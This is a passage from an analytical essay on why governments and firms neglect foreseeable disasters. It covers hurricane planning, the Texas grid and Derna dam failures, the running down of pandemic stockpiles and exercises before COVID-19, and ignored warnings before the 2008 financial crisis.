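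In a second experiment, 130 people could buy lasting protection. They did better, reaching about 80 per cent of full protection by the end, but they still bought less than they should have and bought it too late. This supports the case for durable measures such as levees, which keep working after people have stopped worrying.

Meyer also found that participants protected themselves slightly less after a near miss, but only when the storm was among the strongest. That might describe how residents of New Orleans felt after Ivan. But Georges had the opposite effect on Louisiana's planners, who started work on Pam because of it. Real officials also deliberate in groups, have budgets and can lose their jobs. Meyer says it is unclear whether groups would choose more safely than individuals. His participants were playing for a small chance of winning up to $50, and only 8 per cent had been through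 a hurricane.

The experiments therefore help explain why households dropped their insurance, but explain less about Pam. FEMA's planners remembered Betsy and understood the danger, but they lacked money, and the people who controlled it had little to gain by providing it. Brown became much keener after the 2004 tsunami, which suggests that a disaster elsewhere can partly replace personal experience.

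### Texas and Derna

Incentives may explain the failure of the Texas power grid in February 2021, although voters were not the main problem. After a freeze caused blackouts in 2011, federal regulators recommended that Texan power companies protect their equipment against cold. The companies did not have to comply, and many did too little. Insulating a power station costs money every year but pays off only in a rare freeze, and customers bear most of the loss from a blackout. In 2021 equipment froze again, gas supplies failed, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Texas then required power stations to protect against winter weather, which directly changed the companies' incentives.

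The failure of the dams above Derna, in Libya, fits this pattern less well. Libya's state auditors reported in 2021 that the dams had gone without maintenance despite money set aside for it in 2012 and 2013. In 2022 the hydrologist Abdelwanees Ashoor warned in a paper that a large flood would be catastrophic for the city unless the dams were maintained. A storm destroyed both dams in September 2023, and thousands of people died. Libya had been through civil war and had two rival governments, so its leaders did not face the kind of regular elections that Healy and Malhotra studied. Better-informed voters might have got the buses for New Orleans, but Derna hardly had a functioning government that voters could reward for maintaining the dams.

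## Preparedness that was built and then lost: from H5N1 and SARS to COVID-19

New Orleans had no buses ready because nobody would pay for them before the hurricane, but governments that feared a pandemic often did pay for masks, vaccine research and exercises. They then let much of this preparedness run down. (Preparedness here means the stocks, plans, trained people and institutions that a country keeps ready for a future harm.) In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of experts set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, called the pattern "a cycle of panic and neglect".

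COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, three months later. It has killed about 22 million people, according to an estimate in Baroness Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first report from the UK public inquiry she chairs.

### What earlier outbreaks prompted

Four outbreaks in the previous 25 years had shown governments what a new disease could do, and each led to some action. The figures for the last three come from Hallett.

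| Outbreak | Known cases | Deaths | Some of what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu, Hong Kong, 1997 | 18 | 6 | Hong Kong killed more than a million poultry |
| SARS, 2002–03 | 8,096 | 774 | WHO members rewrote the rules on reporting outbreaks |
| MERS, since 2012 | 2,519 | 866 | South Korea changed its laws on testing and tracing |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2013–16 | 28,616 | 11,310 | Donors paid for disease surveillance in poor countries |

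SARS, MERS and COVID-19 are all caused by coronaviruses. Health workers ended the SARS epidemic without a vaccine, by finding patients, isolating them and tracing their contacts. This worked partly because few people caught SARS without showing symptoms.

### Masks that governments did not replace

In 2005 H5N1 was spreading rapidly among birds, and the WHO asked its members to prepare for an influenza pandemic. France decided to stockpile a billion surgical masks for the sick and a billion FFP2 respirators, which protect the wearer, for nurses, police officers and others at risk. A French Senate committee later found that planners had expected 25 to 30 per cent of the population to fall ill and wanted a box of 50 masks for each patient. Xavier Bertrand, then the health minister, signed contracts with French factories after his Chinese counterpart told him that China would supply itself first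 in an epidemic.

The figures below come from the Senate and from a government answer to the French National Assembly.

| | Surgical masks | FFP2 respirators |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 813 million | 700 million |
| 2012–13 | 730 million | 380 million |
| 2016–17 | 754 million | 0.7 million |
| Start of 2020 | about 100 million usable | 1 million |

FFP2 respirators expire after three to five years. France destroyed old ones almost every year from 2010 and took its last delivery in 2011. Officials justified this with expert advice to use them more narrowly and 2013 guidance that employers were responsible for protecting their own staff. The Senate committee's report, *Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), argues that neither document recommended giving up the national stock. The government never made sure that hospitals and other employers bought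 their own.

The stock of surgical masks shrank later and much faster. A new standard came in during 2014, but the health ministry did not request tests on 613 million old masks until April 2017. The results, which arrived in September 2018, showed that the masks had failed, particularly on filtration and ease of breathing, so discarding them was reasonable. But the director general of health ordered only 50 million new ones, with another 50 million if the budget allowed. A report by Jean-Paul Stahl, an infectious disease specialist, had just recommended planning for a billion, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The rapporteurs found emails showing that the public health agency had changed this report at the director general's request to refer to a "need" for a billion masks instead of a "stock". The health minister learned only in late January 2020 that the stock had almost gone.

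The rapporteurs estimate that restoring the stockpile to a billion surgical masks in 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis. On those prices alone, restocking was worthwhile if the chance of needing the masks before they expired was more than 6 per cent (27/450). There were five influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2018, or about one every 20 years. If the masks last five years, the chance of at least one pandemic in that time is 23 per cent, or 14 per cent counting only the three deadliest. The calculation leaves out the cost of storage, but also the infections that the masks might have prevented.

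One reason for the neglect was that France had prepared energetically for the influenza pandemic of 2009, which turned out to be mild. The Irish Times' *France pays a high price for ignoring those who predicted a pandemic* reports that the 2009 pandemic killed 342 people in France and ruined the career of the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, after which politicians were wary of overreacting. François Bourdillon, who ran the public health agency in 2018, gave the National Assembly a different reason, which was that many of those involved did not really believe masks were useful for the general population. Both may be true, since a politician who fears ridicule for overreacting will readily accept advice that masks do little.

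In the United States the stock shrank because the government used it. In 2006 Congress paid for 104 million N95 respirators, the American equivalent of FFP2, and 52 million surgical masks, according to The Daily Signal's *After Last Pandemic, Task Force Advised Obama to Avert Shortage of Masks*. During the 2009 pandemic the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal government's reserve of medical supplies, sent out 85 million N95s, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Greg Burel, who ran the stockpile, told PBS that the equipment was in place before the disease had spread far.

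A federally backed task force and a trade group for mask manufacturers both urged the government to replace the N95 masks it had used from the stockpile (Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*). The manufacturers had an interest in saying so, but they were right. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced the masks, and about 12 million were left when COVID-19 arrived, according to Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent*. The stockpile's managers had about $600 million a year and gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). That choice was defensible in any one year, but they repeated it for ten years, so the masks were never replaced.

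### Vaccine research and foreign aid

SARS vaccines lost their market when the disease disappeared. Sinovac, a Chinese company, tested one on 36 volunteers in 2004 and then stopped. In Texas, Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had manufactured another by 2016 but could not find the money to test it on people. Hotez told Congress in March 2020 that earlier trials would have given scientists a head start. But he was defending his own project, and a vaccine against SARS might not have worked against a new coronavirus.

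But this work was not lost to the same extent as the masks, because its findings were still usable when COVID-19 arrived. Scientists studying MERS had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna and Pfizer used the same technique in their COVID-19 vaccines. Hotez and Bottazzi's group adapted its own research into a vaccine that India authorised in December 2021.

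Foreign aid followed the cycle more closely. After the Ebola epidemic, the United States committed about $1 billion over five years to help other countries detect outbreaks. As the money ran low in 2018, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention planned to reduce this work from 49 countries to ten, though Congress later provided some more money. In 2017 the World Bank launched a scheme to insure poor countries against pandemics. The scheme paid them about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until the spring of 2020, because its terms required an outbreak to have lasted 12 weeks. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reported in 2019 that 59 countries had written national plans for health security, but none had fully funded its plan.

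### Exercises that exposed the gaps

In February 2016 British health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS. The simulated outbreak began with three patients and grew to 50 cases with about 650 contacts. The participants wanted to know how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

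The health department never assigned these actions to anyone, according to Hallett. Its most senior official told her that staff had partly completed some of them, but nobody wrote the paper on South Korea. The department also suspended its work on quarantine in East Asia to concentrate on other things. Local governments, which would have had to help people isolate, did not hear of the exercise until 2022.

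Much of this was already known in 2016. After an exercise on SARS in June 2003, officials had listed contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes as needing attention.

Exercise Cygnus was much larger, with more than 950 people working through the seventh week of an influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016. They concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They drew 22 detailed lessons, and by June 2020 the government had not completed 14 of them.

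Officials blamed much of the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The board in charge of pandemic preparations did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. But the head of the government's emergency planning office had already warned in August 2017 that the health department had not committed enough resources to the preparations. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, argued that Yellowhammer had made the government "match fit" for COVID-19 because it recruited about 15,000 extra staff. The extra staff no doubt helped, but they could not supply tests or hospital beds that nobody had arranged.

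The United States ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In its scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China, and 586,000 Americans died. Officials found that federal agencies did not know who was in charge and the country could not make enough protective equipment for itself. They had only months to act on these findings before COVID-19. Governments had even less time to act on the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's warning that September that a respiratory disease could spread fast and kill 50 to 80 million people.

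Alice and Cygnus are the most damaging cases. The participants in these exercises specified the harm, and they included the officials responsible for acting, who had more than three years to do so. As with the hurricane exercise in New Orleans, the failure came after people had understood the problem.

### Why Britain planned for influenza

Hallett's best-known finding is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's risk assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while an outbreak of some other new disease would cause 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths.

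Planners had based the smaller scenario on SARS. The experts who advised them in 2013 thought an outbreak of that size likely, but said they could not estimate the chance or effects of anything larger. The health department then treated the size of the SARS outbreak as if it were a limit. Officials assumed that influenza would spread whatever they did, and planned to care for the sick and manage the dead. For a new disease, they planned instead to trace the contacts of a few patients and treat those patients in specialist centres with eight beds in total.

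COVID-19 spread as widely as influenza, but governments could slow it with the methods that had worked against SARS, if they could use them on a large enough scale. Britain had no plan for mass testing, mass tracing or mass quarantine, and had never tried them in an exercise. Officials had assumed they could adapt the 2011 influenza strategy to other diseases, under the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". They never updated the strategy, and ministers abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

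The planners had reasons for their choice. Experts throughout the West considered influenza the greatest risk, and Hallett accepts that it deserved priority. Katharine Hammond, who ran the emergency planning office, said it lacked the staff to work through many scenarios. But a second kind of pandemic would have added only one scenario, and two coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks since 2002. Jimmy Whitworth, an epidemiologist who gave expert evidence, called a coronavirus pandemic "a reasonable bet" before 2020. He and his colleague Charlotte Hammer also thought it unreasonable to expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on that scale, and Hallett agrees.

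But the choice of scenario explains only part of the failure. Cygnus had shown that Britain was not ready for influenza either. Much of what Britain lacked, such as spare capacity in hospitals and care homes, would have helped in either kind of pandemic.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Nobody wrote the briefing paper on South Korea after Exercise Alice. It would have described how the country prepared for outbreaks after a traveller brought MERS there in May 2015. The virus spread through hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. Parliament then gave health officials more power to obtain the phone location and card payment records of infected people. It also allowed regulators to authorise new tests quickly in an emergency. Hospitals built more isolation rooms, and the government organised public and private laboratories into a network.

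On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases of COVID-19, officials met companies and asked them to produce tests. They approved the first test on 4 February, and by March laboratories were testing well over 10,000 people a day. In England, Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Hallett inquiry that Public Health England had refused to use private laboratories. Hancock had his own record to defend, but the agency's chief executive confirmed that it had never planned to do mass testing.

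Taiwan had 346 cases of SARS in 2003, and 37 people died. It set up a national command centre for epidemics the following year and strengthened its powers to quarantine people. On 31 December 2019 officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to look for sick passengers. Wang, Ng and Brook (2020) report in the medical journal JAMA that the government held 44 million surgical masks and 1.9 million N95s in January 2020.

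That is about 1.9 surgical masks per person. France then had about 1.5 usable masks per person, so the size of the stock does not explain the difference in outcomes. Taiwan also banned mask exports within weeks, rationed masks and raised production from about 2 million a day to more than 10 million. France ended up ordering 2.7 billion masks from China, where other buyers were competing for them, as Bertrand had been told to expect.

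By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 and South Korea about 900, while the UK had recorded more than 70,000. According to Hallett, one of the most striking differences was that officials in East Asia believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure, whereas British officials had planned for a pandemic they assumed they could not stop.

The gap in deaths may have other explanations besides preparation. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control who came in. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS or MERS, but it closed its borders, locked down early and had only 25 deaths by the end of the year. Geography clearly helped, but Britain, also an island, left its borders largely open that spring. Geneticists later found that travellers had brought the virus into the country more than 1,000 times.

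Habits may have mattered too. People in Taiwan and South Korea were used to wearing masks and mostly complied with quarantine, though memories of SARS and MERS probably encouraged both.

An earlier outbreak may make people willing to prepare, but it does not make them keep the preparations up, as Canada's experience shows. SARS killed 43 people there, more than in Taiwan. Ontario bought about 55 million respirators afterwards and then let them expire. By the end of 2020, about 15,000 Canadians had died of COVID-19, a far higher rate than in South Korea, though well below the American one. South Korea had to stay prepared for less than five years after MERS, while Taiwan had to do so for 17 years after SARS. Taiwan had additional reasons to stay alert, since it is not a member of the WHO and does not trust Beijing to report outbreaks honestly.

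The best explanation probably combines both factors. Closed borders kept early infections low enough for tracing to work, and the laws and laboratories from the earlier outbreaks made fast tracing possible. Both countries still had large waves of infection in 2022, but their preparations had delayed the spread long enough for most people to be offered a vaccine.

### Whether experts could measure preparedness

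In October 2019, researchers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries on a 100-point scale for their ability to prevent and handle epidemics. The United States came first and the UK second. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that England's deputy chief medical officer called the country an "international exemplar" early in the pandemic.

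| | Rank in 2019 | Score | Recorded COVID-19 deaths per million people by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | about 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | about 1,100 |
| Thailand | 6 | 73.2 | about 1 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | about 18 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | about 5 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 49.1 | less than 1 |

These six countries are a small selection of striking cases, so they are weak evidence that the index is worthless. Worldwide comparisons also make the index look worse than it is, because countries with low scores tend to have younger populations, who are less likely to die of COVID-19, and to record a smaller share of the deaths that do occur.

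Larger studies have produced conflicting results. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in The Lancet, compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in BMJ Global Health, used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths and found that countries with higher scores did better, though the United States was a clear exception. Some of these researchers had helped create the index, but their adjustments are sensible.

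The index may therefore have been somewhat useful for comparing Norway with Niger, but a poor guide to which rich country would cope best. It mostly measured whether a country had laboratories, plans and trained staff, and could not show whether leaders would use them in time.

### Preparedness since COVID-19

Since COVID-19 began, governments have made some of the preparations the monitoring board wanted. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022, which awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, but the WHO and the World Bank had estimated that the world needed to spend an additional $10.5 billion a year. The UK broadened the disease scenarios in its risk assessment in 2022, and in autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus. The United States rebuilt its stock of N95s to about 142 million by late November 2020, but WHYY's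 *A revamped Strategic National Stockpile still can’t match the pandemic’s latest surge* reports that this was still too few for that winter.

The most ambitious project is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. The WHO's members adopted it in May 2025, but they can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the benefits of research on them (Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). Poorer countries don't want to share samples and genetic sequences without a guarantee that they will get the resulting vaccines. Richer countries want companies to be able to use the sequences anonymously, which would make the guarantee hard to enforce, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

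WHO member states missed their May 2026 deadline for finalizing the PABS annex to the Pandemic Agreement. Another round of talks in September ended without consensus, and some delegates saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November they were aiming for May 2027. The countries are arguing over something valuable, so the delay is not simply neglect, but the memory of COVID-19 is fading in the meantime.

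The United States will probably not take part. President Donald Trump ordered it to leave the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In August 2025 his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the kind that Moderna and Pfizer had produced within a year of the outbreak. Kennedy said that these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections and that the money should go to other types. He and Trump remembered the pandemic but drew a different lesson from it than most public health experts did.

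Kennedy's department had already cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine in May 2025. By then H5N1, which had killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997, was spreading among American dairy cattle and had infected about 70 people in the United States.

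## Warnings against a profitable consensus: the 2008 financial crisis

Unlike letting masks expire, the lending behind the 2008 financial crisis was very profitable for years, so anyone who warned about it was asking banks to give up income and regulators to interfere with a business that seemed to work.

In the early 2000s American lenders gave many mortgages to people with poor credit records, known as subprime borrowers. Banks bundled the loans and sold slices of the bundles to investors around the world. House prices began to fall in 2006, and many borrowers defaulted. In August 2007 banks became reluctant to lend to one another, because nobody knew who would bear the losses. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and the world went through its worst recession since the 1930s.

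### Who warned, and of what

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator of derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company defaults. In a paper published in May 1998, the CFTC asked whether it should oversee derivatives that firms traded privately, outside any exchange. Although the CFTC had only asked questions, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Securities and Exchange Commission announced the same day that they had "grave concerns" about the paper. Born told Congress that summer that dangers could build up in the private market without any federal agency knowing.

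In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and 14 financial firms put in $3.6 billion to rescue it. Its near-collapse illustrated Born's warning. But the next month Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from writing new rules on private derivatives, and in 2000 it exempted most of them from regulation. In 2008 the government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold guarantees on mortgage securities that it could not honour. Born had correctly seen that regulators would not know who owed what to whom, though she had not predicted a mortgage crisis, and the market for such guarantees was tiny in 1998.

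Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, worried about the mortgages themselves, but his warning was much less forceful than it seems in retrospect. Around 2000 he privately urged Alan Greenspan, the chairman, to send examiners into the lending companies that banks owned. Greenspan opposed this, and Gramlich did not take it to the full board. In a 2004 speech he described abuses in subprime lending but still thought that its growth had probably done much more good than harm.

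In September 2004 Chris Swecker, an assistant director of the FBI, said that mortgage fraud could become an "epidemic". He thought the authorities could still prevent losses like those of the savings and loan crisis, in which more than 1,000 American savings institutions had failed. The FBI had moved many agents to counterterrorism after the 11 September attacks. By 2007 it had about 120 agents working on mortgage fraud, compared with about 1,000 who had worked on the savings and loan crisis.

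The broadest warnings came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves the world's central banks. Its economists Claudio Borio, Philip Lowe and William White argued that debt and asset prices could rise dangerously while inflation stayed low. A central bank that watched only inflation would see no reason to raise interest rates. Borio and White developed the argument in *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004), which they had presented in August 2003 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where leading central bankers meet each summer.

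### Measuring a credit boom

Central bankers often replied that nobody can recognise a bubble until it bursts. Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, thought that they did not need to. They could ask instead whether the financial system was becoming fragile, and Borio and Lowe proposed a simple way to measure this:

credit gap = 100 × (private credit ÷ GDP) − trend.

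The trend is a smooth line through past values of the same ratio. If credit is 120 per cent of GDP and the trend is 114 per cent, the gap is 6 percentage points. A gap can build up through one year of very fast growth or several years of fairly fast growth. To avoid hindsight, Borio and Lowe calculated the trend for each year using only data up to that year.

They tested the gap and some alternatives on 34 countries, which had 38 banking crises between 1970 and 1999. The table gives results for crises within a year. Its second and fourth rows include figures calculated from their published ratios.

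| Signal | Crises predicted | False alarms, as a share of non-crisis periods |
|---|---|---|
| Credit gap above 4 points | 79% | about 18% |
| Credit gap above 10 points | 37% | about 7% |
| Share prices 40% above trend | 50% | about 15% |
| Credit gap above 4 points and share prices 40% above trend | about 40% | under 5% |

Because crises are rare, even a false alarm rate of 18 per cent means that most alarms would be false. If every country had data for all 30 years, there would be 1,020 country-years. The first signal would have caught 30 of the 38 crises and given about 177 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would have been followed by a crisis within a year.

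Some of these alarms were just early. Allowing three years instead of one for a crisis to follow reduced the number of false alarms by about a fifth. The list of crises also left out the severe strains in American and British banking in the early 1990s, so a signal before those counted as false. On the other hand, Borio and Lowe chose their thresholds using the same crises they were trying to predict, which probably made the results look better. The gap also measures only a country's own borrowing. It was well above 4 points in the United States by the mid-2000s, but it could not have signalled the crisis in Germany, where credit was weak and banks lost money on American mortgages.

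A one-in-seven chance might well justify stricter mortgage standards under the cost-loss rule, but might not justify increasing interest rates until unemployment rises.

### Rajan's mechanism

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explained why bankers would take such risks. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, began with how firms paid people to manage other people's money. In the 1950s and 1960s, a bank manager had a largely fixed salary and little reason to gamble. By 2005, investment managers earned more when they beat their competitors, and successful funds attracted new money much faster than unsuccessful ones lost it. Managers therefore gained more from high returns than they lost from low ones.

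The easiest way to produce high returns is to take a risk that rarely causes a loss. Suppose a fund guarantees $100 million of a company's debt for a fee of $2 million a year, and the company has a 3 per cent chance each year of defaulting and paying nothing. The guarantee loses $1 million a year on average. But if the manager takes a fifth of any profit, he earns $400,000 in every year without a default, and he has a 74 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.97¹⁰). Until a default happens, he looks highly skilled. Rajan called this kind of risk a tail risk, after the thin end of a probability distribution.

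Managers also have reason to copy one another. They lose customers if they sit out a boom, but if they lose money along with everybody else, they can blame the market and find another job. Copying pushes prices away from what assets are worth, which makes a sudden fall more likely. Rajan thought low interest rates made both habits worse, because managers had to take more risk to reach the same return.

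Rajan argued that banks would feed the boom, even though they could sell their loans and the risk with them. If investors wanted mortgages, banks would supply them, including risky "interest-only" ones. Banks also usually kept the riskiest slice of each bundle of loans. In a typical arrangement, the owner of the bottom slice takes losses up to 3 per cent of the bundle's value, the owner of the middle slice takes the next 4 per cent, and the owners of the top slices lose nothing until losses pass 7 per cent. If 5 per cent of the money is lost, the bottom slice is worthless and the middle one has lost half its value.

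In the financial panic of 1998, investors moved their money into banks because they thought banks were safe, and the banks lent it to firms that needed it. Rajan's last point was that this might not happen again if banks had losses of their own and nobody knew where the losses were. Banks might then stop trusting one another, and "the inter-bank market could freeze up", causing a full-blown crisis.

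This is close to what happened in 2007 and 2008. The main thing Rajan missed was that banks such as Citigroup and UBS lost huge sums on top slices, which they had kept because they thought them almost riskless. He also called the probability of a meltdown "still small" and gave no estimate of it.

His proposals were modest. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, the spoken version of the paper, suggested that managers keep perhaps 10 per cent of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after leaving. He also wanted supervisors to look beyond banks to institutions such as hedge funds. He argued, much in line with the cost-loss rule, that officials could not keep citing uncertainty as a reason not to act if the consequences of doing nothing were large enough.

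### The reception at Jackson Hole

Rajan gave his talk on 27 August 2005 at a conference celebrating Greenspan's career. Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, gave the official reply. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) set out what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", that financial innovation generally made the system safer and that firms' efforts to protect themselves usually worked better than regulation.

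Kohn had evidence for his view. Output and inflation in rich countries had been steadier for 20 years. Between 2001 and 2003 share prices had fallen unusually far and defaults had risen, yet banks had kept lending. Japan, whose financial sector had caused more trouble than any other rich country's, still relied on the kind of traditional banks whose decline Rajan seemed to regret. Kohn also thought that most managers' employers were "in the market for the long haul" and would set pay sensibly.

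That last argument was the weakest. Rajan had already explained why investors might tolerate short-term risk-taking. High returns attract new money to a fund, which lowers average costs for everyone in it. Kohn was not convinced, but he offered little evidence about how firms paid people.

In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2005), Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary and then president of Harvard, compared finance to transport. People once travelled under their own power, he said, then came to depend on trains, planes and a few large airports. They grew complacent and the worst accidents became much worse, but almost everyone would call the change an improvement. Walker, in *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy, and Unintended Consequences*, quotes Summers as saying that Rajan's paper had a "slightly Luddite premise".

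The analogy has some merit, but Rajan had already said that financial change had made the world much better off. Air travel became safe under strict regulation, with investigators studying every serious crash, so the comparison could just as well support Rajan. It also leaves out contagion, since one bank's failure can bring down others, while a plane crash doesn't cause other planes to crash.

The economist Hyun Song Shin said in *Commentary* (2005) that he had more sympathy than Kohn with Rajan's diagnosis. He agreed that markets may sometimes fail to supply enough liquidity, the ability to sell assets or borrow quickly when necessary. But Otmar Issing, who had helped to run the European Central Bank, recalled at an event in Borio's honour that the overwhelming majority thought Rajan was wrong (*Monetary policy*, 2024).

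### Why officials and banks carried on

One reason was the belief that central banks could clean up after a bubble at less cost to the economy than preventing it. According to Issing, the economists Alan Blinder and Ricardo Reis noted at the same conference that the crash that began in 2000 had destroyed some $8 trillion of wealth but caused only a tiny recession and brought down no sizeable bank. They expected that if cleaning up had worked after such a large bubble, it would work after smaller ones.

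They were generalising from a crash in shares. Rajan had warned in his paper that a shock to credit markets might do more damage, and he later explained why in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020). A pension fund whose shares fall can wait for them to recover, but a bank that borrows for a few weeks at a time must keep finding new lenders. If it can't, it defaults, and some of its lenders may then default too.

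He added that investors have good reason to take more risk if the central bank won't restrain a boom but will clean up after a crash by cutting interest rates. White called restraining a boom "leaning" against it, and the dispute became known as clean versus lean.

Confidence in private firms made restraining the boom seem unnecessary as well as expensive. In 2002 Greenspan said that complex financial instruments had contributed to a "far more flexible, efficient, and resilient financial system". In October 2008 he told Congress that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders had failed to protect their own shareholders. His surprise seems genuine, which suggests that officials like him had not been hiding a danger they recognised.

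Some bankers recognised the danger but kept taking risks because of competition. Rajan remembers that, during a coffee break after his talk, two people from private firms told two powerful central bankers, "You guys have to stop us." The central bankers answered that the firms could take care of it, so each group was relying on the other. Rajan told this story 15 years later and may have made it neater than the event was, but the logic is sound. A bank that stopped buying mortgage securities in 2005 would have shown lower profits than its rivals for about two years, and its chief executive might have lost his job before events proved him right.

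In July 2007, Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, described the pressure to keep lending for company buyouts. He told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He resigned that November after Citigroup announced enormous losses on mortgages.

Competition also affected who was left inside the banks to give warnings. In late 2006 or early 2007, Rajan asked a group of risk managers why they weren't worried. One told him afterwards that anybody who had been worried had already been fired. This is one anonymous remark, and most banks surely kept some cautious staff. But firing people can teach the remaining staff to keep quiet, much as harsher punishments taught Stalin's spies.

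The IMF had less excuse, because it had no profits to lose. In 2011 its own evaluators reported that it had missed the danger because of groupthink and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a financial crisis. Its economists were uncomfortable challenging the American and British authorities, who had better data and many highly qualified staff. Some also feared that disagreeing with their superiors would hurt their careers. The IMF had praised American finance as a model for other countries, even though its chief economist had given the Jackson Hole warning.

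### Whether the warnings deserved to be believed

Defenders of the officials say that the warnings gave no date, often concerned other dangers, and came from people who had cried wolf before.

The first point is true but weak. White admits in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2025) that he did not expect Lehman to be the firm that failed. He compares the system to an overinflated balloon that will burst at some unpredictable point. But regulators do not need to know when a crisis will come to raise lending standards, just as New Orleans did not need a hurricane's date to find bus drivers.

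The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Early Analysis and Diagnosis of Factors Leading to the Crisis* lists about two dozen warnings up to 2006, and they describe different dangers. In 2004 the IMF was "particularly concerned" about house prices in Britain, Australia, Ireland and Spain, and less so about the United States. Ireland and Spain later had terrible crashes, but Australia had none. Other warnings concerned credit ratings, household debt, or a sudden reversal of the large trade imbalances between countries. The evaluators also drew up the list after the crisis, so it leaves out the many forecasts of disasters that never came.

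Rajan's warning holds up fairly well against this objection. He mentioned risky mortgages only in passing, but he described how the losses would spread. The BIS economists were vaguer about what form a crisis would take, though they identified excessive credit as the cause and showed how to measure it.

The charge of crying wolf does not fit Rajan, who was generally enthusiastic about financial markets. It fits the BIS better. White says the BIS had been writing about the problems of excessive debt since the early 1990s, and in 2025 he still thought that "the big one" was to come. Someone who always expects a crisis will eventually be right. But the BIS could point to the Asian crisis of 1997, which had followed a credit boom of the kind it worried about. Borio and Lowe had also published their error rates, which made it easier to judge how much to trust their warnings than it is with most.

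A better defence of the central banks is that higher interest rates might not have helped. Issing concedes that almost all the studies he knows found that tighter monetary policy could not have prevented the crisis and would have done too much harm to growth and jobs. He objects that these studies covered only sharp increases. He thinks small early increases, explained publicly, might have discouraged banks from borrowing so much, which is possible, though nobody has shown it.

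This defence does not cover mortgage regulation. Since 1994 the Federal Reserve had had the power to ban unfair practices by every mortgage lender in the country, but it did not issue broad rules until July 2008, when most of the bad loans had already been made. Rajan's warning meets three of the four tests of clearness, because it specified a serious harm, came from a credible source and reached the right people. The fourth test, whether a useful response was available, is the hardest to judge, because his proposal on pay might have achieved little. The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz later found that banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake did no better in the crisis. But cheap measures against bad mortgages were available, and Gramlich had been asking for one since about 2000. Failing to use them is much harder to excuse than failing to raise interest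 rates.

### What governments adopted afterwards

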